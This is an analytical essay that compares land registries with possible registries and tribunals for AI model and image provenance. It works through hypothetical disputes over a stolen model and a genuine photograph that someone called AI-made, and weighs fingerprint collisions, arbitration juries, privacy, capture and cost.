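A registry for AI provenance would have to accept a short list of claims, check and date them, let others search them, correct mistakes, compensate the people those mistakes harm and hear appeals. Land registries do all of this, and most of it could work for AI models with some adjustment. The main exception is the power to make an entry conclusive, because a law can't change who trained a model in the way it can decide who owns a house.

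Pictures and video are harder to register because there are far too many files to examine. A tribunal that examines a file only when somebody disputes it is more realistic for them than a registry.

### Matching the functions of a land registry

| Function | Land registry | AI provenance | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrable claims | A closed list of rights, such as ownership and mortgages | "We trained this model", "we derived it from that one", "we hold the right to license it" | The first two are facts about the past, not rights |
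| Checking at entry | An official confirms that the seller is the registered owner | An examiner looks at training records | A new model has no earlier entry to compare |
| Priority in time | The earlier filing usually prevails | The earlier filing counts as evidence | A thief may file first |
| Notice to others | Buyers look up the parcel | Buyers look up a hash or fingerprint | One changed byte gives a new hash, and fingerprints can match by accident |
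| Correction | The land goes back to one owner | The entry changes | Copies of the model keep running |
| Compensation | A fund pays, often up to the land's value | A fund pays up to a fixed cap | A model's value is hard to establish |
| Appeal | A tribunal or court | The same | The parties may be in different countries |

Ownership of a house is a legal status, so a statute can give Olive's house to whoever appears in the register. Who trained a model is a matter of fact, so an entry listing Quay as the trainer of Northfield's model would be false whatever the statute said. A legislature could make the entry conclusive about who may sell licences, but a thief who filed first might then acquire that right.

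Possession also helps to expose mistakes about who owns land. A buyer who visits Olive's house may find her living there. But holding a copy of a model doesn't show who trained it, and Northfield could use its own copy for years without learning that Quay had registered the model.

Some apparent conflicts would disappear if the register recorded different kinds of claim separately. For example, a company that trained a model and one that commissioned it would appear to have conflicting claims only if the register listed both as "owner".

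Blended models are harder to register. If a developer averages the weights of three models, the result has three ancestors, and their contributions can't be separated the way a surveyor can separate two parcels of land. If each ancestor was also a blend of three, the new model has up to nine further ancestors. A register could list them all, but it couldn't establish each one's share.

To decide priority, Shao and colleagues propose invalidating the later registration if two parties can both show a fingerprint in the same model. This rule is easy to apply but rewards whoever files first. A gentler rule would presume that the earlier filer's claim is valid but let the other party rebut it with dated training records.

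Compensation would need a limit, because fees have to cover the payouts, as they do for land. If each entry carried a £500 fee and one in 1,000 led to a payout, the fund could pay at most £500,000 per mistake, even before running costs. A bank might lend far more than that against a successful model, so it would have to buy extra insurance or do its own checks.

Correcting a mistake would do less harm in an AI registry than in a land registry, where Olive or Ben may lose a home. If an AI registry replaces Quay's name with Northfield's, customers can often keep running the model and pay their licence fees to Northfield instead.

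### Registering signers

A registry of signers would be the cheapest design. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes something close to it for AI agents, which are programs that act on somebody's behalf. An agent could do business through a special legal entity called an A-corp, and a national registry would record who owned each A-corp and which public keys were used to manage it. According to the paper, anyone dealing with the agent could check its signature against the registry in milliseconds.

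Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) also support a focus on companies, and argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers rather than particular models.

The buyer who holds two valid signatures on one model could use such a register to confirm that Northfield and Quay are both real companies and to find out where to sue them. This is somewhat useful, since many fraudulent signers want to avoid being found. But the register would not help the buyer choose between the companies, because both would be properly registered.

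### Registering released models

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) called on governments to register models roughly at or above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Developers would confidentially disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not have to hand over the model itself. Using an unregistered model would be illegal.

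A year later, a team that included Hadfield proposed a fuller design in *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024). Developers would register a model before releasing it and confirm or update the entry twice a year. The entry would include the computing power used in training and the amount, type and provenance of the training data. Governments would fine non-compliant developers a percentage of their turnover.

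These details would be useful evidence against Quay, which would have to invent a training history for a model it never trained. But both proposals are meant for government oversight. If entries are confidential, Northfield can't search them for its own model, so rival claimants wouldn't learn of each other's claims from the registry. Most smaller models would also fall below the threshold. Hadfield and colleagues want substantial penalties for deceptive disclosures, including removal from the register, but don't say how an official would decide which of two developers was lying.

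Shao and colleagues propose something closer to a registry that decides disputes. An intellectual property office or AI regulator would store each model's fingerprint and compare fingerprints if a developer complained. They favour existing offices because developers already register other intellectual property there, and because AI regulators are starting to examine models before release. The office would decide whether one model came from another, and a court would handle licences and contracts. They don't know whether their method, or existing ones, can work for models whose output involves randomness, such as the diffusion models behind many image generators.

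Another proposal, IBis, links models to the data used to build them. *Is Your AI Truly Yours?* (Sai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype with linked registers of datasets, licences and models on a private blockchain. A model's owner could find its datasets in about 1.5 seconds and the licences in about three. A program can also check whether a licence has expired or forbids use in a particular country.

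IBis assumes that the system can identify every copyright owner and that each dataset has only one, so the hardest disputes have to be settled outside it. If Amara and a thief both claim her flood photograph, someone has to decide who owns it before IBis can record a licence from the right person.

### Registering every file

In *Content ARCs*, Balan, Gilbert and Collomosse (2025) describe a way for AI developers to find and pay the owners of creative work. A developer would look up a picture by its watermark or fingerprint, read the owner's terms and pay automatically. They consider a single global registry impractical and suggest linking many registries through a shared search point. They leave open who would run the registries and who would be liable for mistakes. They also found that some existing systems, such as Story Protocol, don't verify that a work is authentic before recording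 it.

The number of files causes a mathematical problem too. For $n$ pictures with random 64-bit fingerprints, the chance that at least two share a fingerprint is about

$$1-e^{-n^2/2^{65}},$$

which reaches 50% at five billion pictures. One accidental pair among five billion would hardly matter. But people crop and compress pictures, so a useful registry also has to accept fingerprints that are slightly different.

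Suppose it accepts a difference of up to eight bits out of 64. About 5.1 billion of the possible fingerprints are that close to any given one. In a registry of five billion pictures, a new picture would have on average

$$\frac{5\times10^9 \times 5.1\times10^9}{2^{64}} \approx 1.4$$

accidental matches. So the owner of almost any new photograph might have to answer a stranger's claim. Longer fingerprints make chance matches much rarer, but Balan and colleagues report that even a 256-bit system called PDQ produces false matches when someone makes small changes to a picture.

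### A tribunal with no register

A tribunal could avoid most of this work by waiting for a dispute. One already exists for blockchain users. In *Governing the large language model commons* (Makridis and Ammons, 2025), it is part of a plan to license creative work to AI developers through several overlapping authorities instead of a single central office. Blockchain tokens would record owners and licence terms, and disputes could go to Kleros, an online arbitration system, with ordinary courts still available. Kleros works like this:

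1. Both sides agree to accept its ruling, usually in the program that governs their transaction. The program can lock up the disputed token or money.
2. Kleros draws jurors at random from volunteers who have deposited its digital currency. A larger deposit gives a volunteer a higher chance of selection.
3. The parties upload evidence. Jurors may not discuss it with each other.
4. The jurors vote secretly, and the program carries out the majority's decision.
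5. Jurors in the majority receive a reward. Those in the minority lose part of their deposit.
6. A party who wants to appeal pays a higher fee for a larger jury.

Makridis and Ammons report that Kleros had handled more than 900 disputes by 2023, typically within days and often for tens of dollars. In 2020 a Mexican court enforced an arbitrator's award that followed a Kleros verdict about unpaid rent. The landlord and tenant had agreed to the process in advance, which Amara and a thief would not have done.

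The rewards encourage jurors to vote as they expect others to vote, which works well if the truth is the most obvious answer. Some of the evidence that Makridis and Ammons cite for the system's accuracy comes from a trial in which jurors sorted pictures of cats and dogs. That task is much easier than deciding whether one company copied another's model.

A larger jury on appeal may not help either. If each of $n$ jurors independently reaches the right answer with probability $p$, and $n$ is odd, the majority is right with probability

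$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If each juror independently has a probability $p = 0.6$ of being right, the chance that the majority is right rises from 65% with three jurors to 79% with fifteen. But for $p = 0.4$, it falls from 35% to 21%. In a case like the accusation against Upstage, $p$ could fall below one half, because many laypeople would take a similarity of 96.8% as proof of copying even if unrelated models often score that high. Makridis and Ammons accept that intricate copyright cases may be too difficult for a lay jury, and say that Kleros is trying to address this with specialised courts.

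### The most plausible combination

The most workable design is probably a voluntary register of claims about released models, with a specialist tribunal that also hears disputes about unregistered pictures.

A developer would register its name, the kind of claim, the model's hash and a hash of the model's training records. A clerk would check the developer's identity, and the register would label the claim "filed, not examined". If two claims conflicted, the earlier one would be presumed valid, but this presumption could be rebutted. By registering, a developer would agree to accept the tribunal's rulings, subject to appeal in court.

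The two disputes below show how this might work. The time limits are assumptions, and the 20-day reply period is taken from the rules for domain names.

### A false claim to a model

Northfield registers a translation model in March. In May, Quay registers the identical files and says that it trained them.

1. The hashes match, so the registry notifies both companies and marks Quay's claim as disputed. Quay pays a deposit, which it will lose if the tribunal finds that it lied.
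2. Both companies have 20 days to submit evidence. Northfield filed first, so Quay has to prove that it probably trained the model.
3. An examiner receives the evidence in confidence. Similarity tests can't separate identical files, so the examiner looks at intermediate versions of the model, dated invoices for computing time and statements from engineers.
4. The examiner chooses a short stretch of the claimed training and repeats it from one saved version to the next.
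5. After about three months, a panel publishes its reasons and rejects Quay's claim. Quay has 28 days to appeal to a court, which could take a year or more.

Northfield might also have a fingerprint in the model as evidence. *iSeal* (2025) describes one that a developer inserts during training using a secret key. Someone who copies the finished model can't reproduce the fingerprint, and someone who retrains it can claim only the new version. The fingerprint would help against an outsider, but less against a former partner who had taken part in the training and had a copy of the key.

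If Quay had registered in February, Northfield would have the burden of proof. It could still win if its records were older and more complete than Quay's. An honest developer that had kept no records would probably lose, and this is the main way the presumption could lead to an unjust result.

Quay might answer that it commissioned the model. The tribunal could then confirm that Northfield trained it and leave the contract dispute to a court or an arbitrator. The register would show both the finding and the unresolved claim to the rights.

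The loser would pay for the examination. Suppose a bank had lent Quay £2 million because of Quay's entry in the register. If a clerk had already marked the claim as disputed, the bank took a known risk and could recover nothing from the fund. If the clerk had forgotten to mark it, the fund would pay the bank's loss up to the cap of £500,000, and the bank would have to pursue Quay for the rest.

This procedure wouldn't catch Quay if it stole the model and sold it without registering it. The tribunal couldn't compel Quay to answer unless a law gave it that power, though websites that host models might agree to follow the tribunal's findings.

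### A genuine photograph that someone calls AI-made

A newspaper publishes Amara's picture of the flood, which shows a failed city barrier. A city official says AI made the picture. Amara never registered it, and most copies online have lost their credential. The newspaper asks the tribunal for a ruling.

1. Within two days, a case officer asks the official for evidence. The tribunal issues no warning label yet, since otherwise anyone could discredit a picture by complaining about it.
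2. The official submits a positive result from an AI detector. Because the official wants the tribunal to declare the picture AI-made, the official has to prove it.
3. Amara supplies the original file with its credential, the pictures she took just before and after, and the names of two people who were there.
4. An examiner checks whether anyone has revoked the camera's certificate, compares the scene with rainfall records and other people's videos, and asks AI companies to look for their watermarks.
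5. After about three weeks, a panel chooses between "AI-made", "genuine" and "not established".

The third result is necessary because failing to prove that AI made the picture doesn't prove that it is genuine. Amara has to provide enough evidence to get a finding in her favour. With only a compressed copy and no witnesses, "not established" might be the fairest result, although it would leave her under suspicion.

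Three weeks is fast for a tribunal but slow for news, so the newspaper would do better to publish Amara's original and the other evidence at once and treat the ruling as later confirmation. The tribunal would mainly help readers who didn't already trust the newspaper.

Suppose the panel wrongly rules that AI made the picture, and the newspaper stops hiring Amara. The fund could replace the lost fees she can document, up to its cap. She paid no registration fee, so the money would have to come from taxpayers or from the platforms that rely on the rulings. The tribunal could withdraw its finding as soon as new evidence appeared, but some people would still remember her for faking a picture of a flood.

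### Anonymous witnesses and small publishers

A registry could expose people who have good reasons to hide. In its study of potential harms, C2PA acknowledges that states might misuse its system for surveillance. It also warns that when someone deletes sensitive data from a credential, a lookup service may still find an older version containing that data. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* points out that a product could override C2PA's privacy guidance.

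Designers could keep names out of the public record. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a registry of AI agents and data with a "name-blind" public record of registered items and what happens to them. This protects people from ordinary readers, but not necessarily from a government that can seize any private file linking the entries to names. Witnesses are safest if their identities are never collected, which is another reason to avoid registering every picture. A newspaper could bring a case for a photographer without naming them to the other side, though anonymous evidence would carry less weight.

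Small publishers already face barriers to signing their own content. Earlier versions of C2PA's specification let a product sign on behalf of a person or organisation that was not on a trust list. Since version 2.0, signers have needed a place in C2PA's trust system for their signatures to be trusted, and C2PA accepts that this may make things harder for smaller organisations. A registry could waive its fees for them. It should also tell readers not to count a missing entry against anyone, as C2PA does for missing credentials. But readers may still count it against them, especially once all the large publishers have registered.

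### Capture by companies or governments

Large AI companies have the money and expertise to run a registry, but they also have the most to gain from controlling it. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that companies building AI agents should not own or operate the legal infrastructure that governs them, because nobody should judge their own case. Makridis and Ammons fear that large companies will buy the rights to so much content that they can dictate terms to everyone else. Arruñada warns that small private blockchains are easier to manipulate and could help established companies collude.

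Handing the registry to a government would solve only part of this. An official who disliked Amara's picture might pressure the people judging it. It would help if one body kept the register, another appointed the panels, and neither could choose the panel for a particular case. The register could also use a public log like Sigstore's, which would protect the public from secret changes by the registrar but not from a biased ruling.

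### Cost and rival registries

Examining every model would be expensive. Suppose developers release a million models a year, an examination costs £200 and one model in 10,000 leads to a dispute. Examining them all would cost £200 million and prevent at most 100 disputes, so it would be worthwhile only if the average dispute caused more than £2 million of harm. Disputes over most models wouldn't cause that much, so the combined design checks only identities at entry. The drawback is that many false claims would stay on the register until somebody challenged them.

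National registries might also contradict each other. Northfield could be the first to register a set of files in Britain, and Quay the first to register the same files in Singapore. Arruñada raises a similar problem for land, saying that designers would have to prevent owners from registering the same property on two blockchains. McKernon and colleagues want each country to run its own model registry but make it compatible with international standards. Shared standards would let Northfield find Quay's entry, but it would take a treaty or a local law to make a Singaporean tribunal accept a British decision.

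A single world registry isn't essential, since countries manage with separate patents for the same invention. But Quay could register in the country with the laxest checks and show its certificate to customers elsewhere.

### Official mistakes

A wrong entry may do more harm than no entry, because people check less carefully when they see an official record. A bank that would have questioned Quay's signature might accept Quay's registration unchecked.

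A registry can reduce this risk by stating exactly what it checked, clearly marking claims as "filed" or "examined", and accepting liability, which gives it a reason to be careful. These measures are only partly convincing, because people often read a badge as a general endorsement. Quay would have every reason to advertise that it was "officially registered" without mentioning that nobody had examined its claim. A registry that couldn't police such advertising should probably register only dates and identities, and leave out unexamined claims of authorship.

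### Doing without a registry

When nobody else claims a model, signatures and contracts are enough. A hospital that buys software from Northfield every year can check the signature on each update, and if a file is faulty, the contract determines who pays.

Repeat dealings also give suppliers a reason to be honest. If a supplier earns $\pi$ a year from a customer, discounts future income at a rate $r$ and has a probability $q$ of being caught, cheating is worthwhile only if the immediate gain $G$ satisfies

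$$G > \frac{q\pi}{r}.$$

A supplier that earns £100,000 a year from a relationship, with a discount rate of 10% and an even chance of being caught, would need to gain more than £500,000 by cheating to profit from it. This assumes that the relationship would otherwise continue indefinitely. The prospect of losing future income does little to deter a company that is about to close.

Arruñada expects shared records to be most useful in these closed networks of suppliers, where companies can see whether a partner has performed and decide whether to keep trading. He also sees a disadvantage for long-term partners who deliberately keep part of their agreement informal. A permanent record could let a dissatisfied partner argue in court that past favours had become obligations, so they might do each other fewer favours.

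Known publishers need little help from a registry either. C2PA bases its trust model on an existing relationship between the signer and the reader. A reader who already trusts a newspaper only needs to know that a picture came from it, and a valid signature linked to the newspaper can show that.

Trust lists can also compete. A newsroom might use IPTC's list of publishers while a bank keeps its own list of model developers. If one list admits a fraudster, the others may not, whereas a single registry's mistake would expose everyone who relied on it. Arruñada objects to competing registrars because fraudsters would choose the most careless one. That objection is weaker here because readers choose the list, and those who choose badly suffer the loss and have a reason to switch.

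These arguments cover most models and pictures, but not disputes between strangers. The bank that knows neither Northfield nor Quay still can't choose between them. Reputation also does little against a signer who disappears after one sale. The shopkeeper framed by a forger never chose a trust list or signed a contract, and has to persuade people who may trust the wrong signer.

Courts can hear all of these disputes and, unlike a voluntary tribunal, can order Quay to hand over its training records. That power may justify the delay and legal fees when the dispute is over a valuable model, but it seldom will when the dispute is over a photograph that earned Amara £200.
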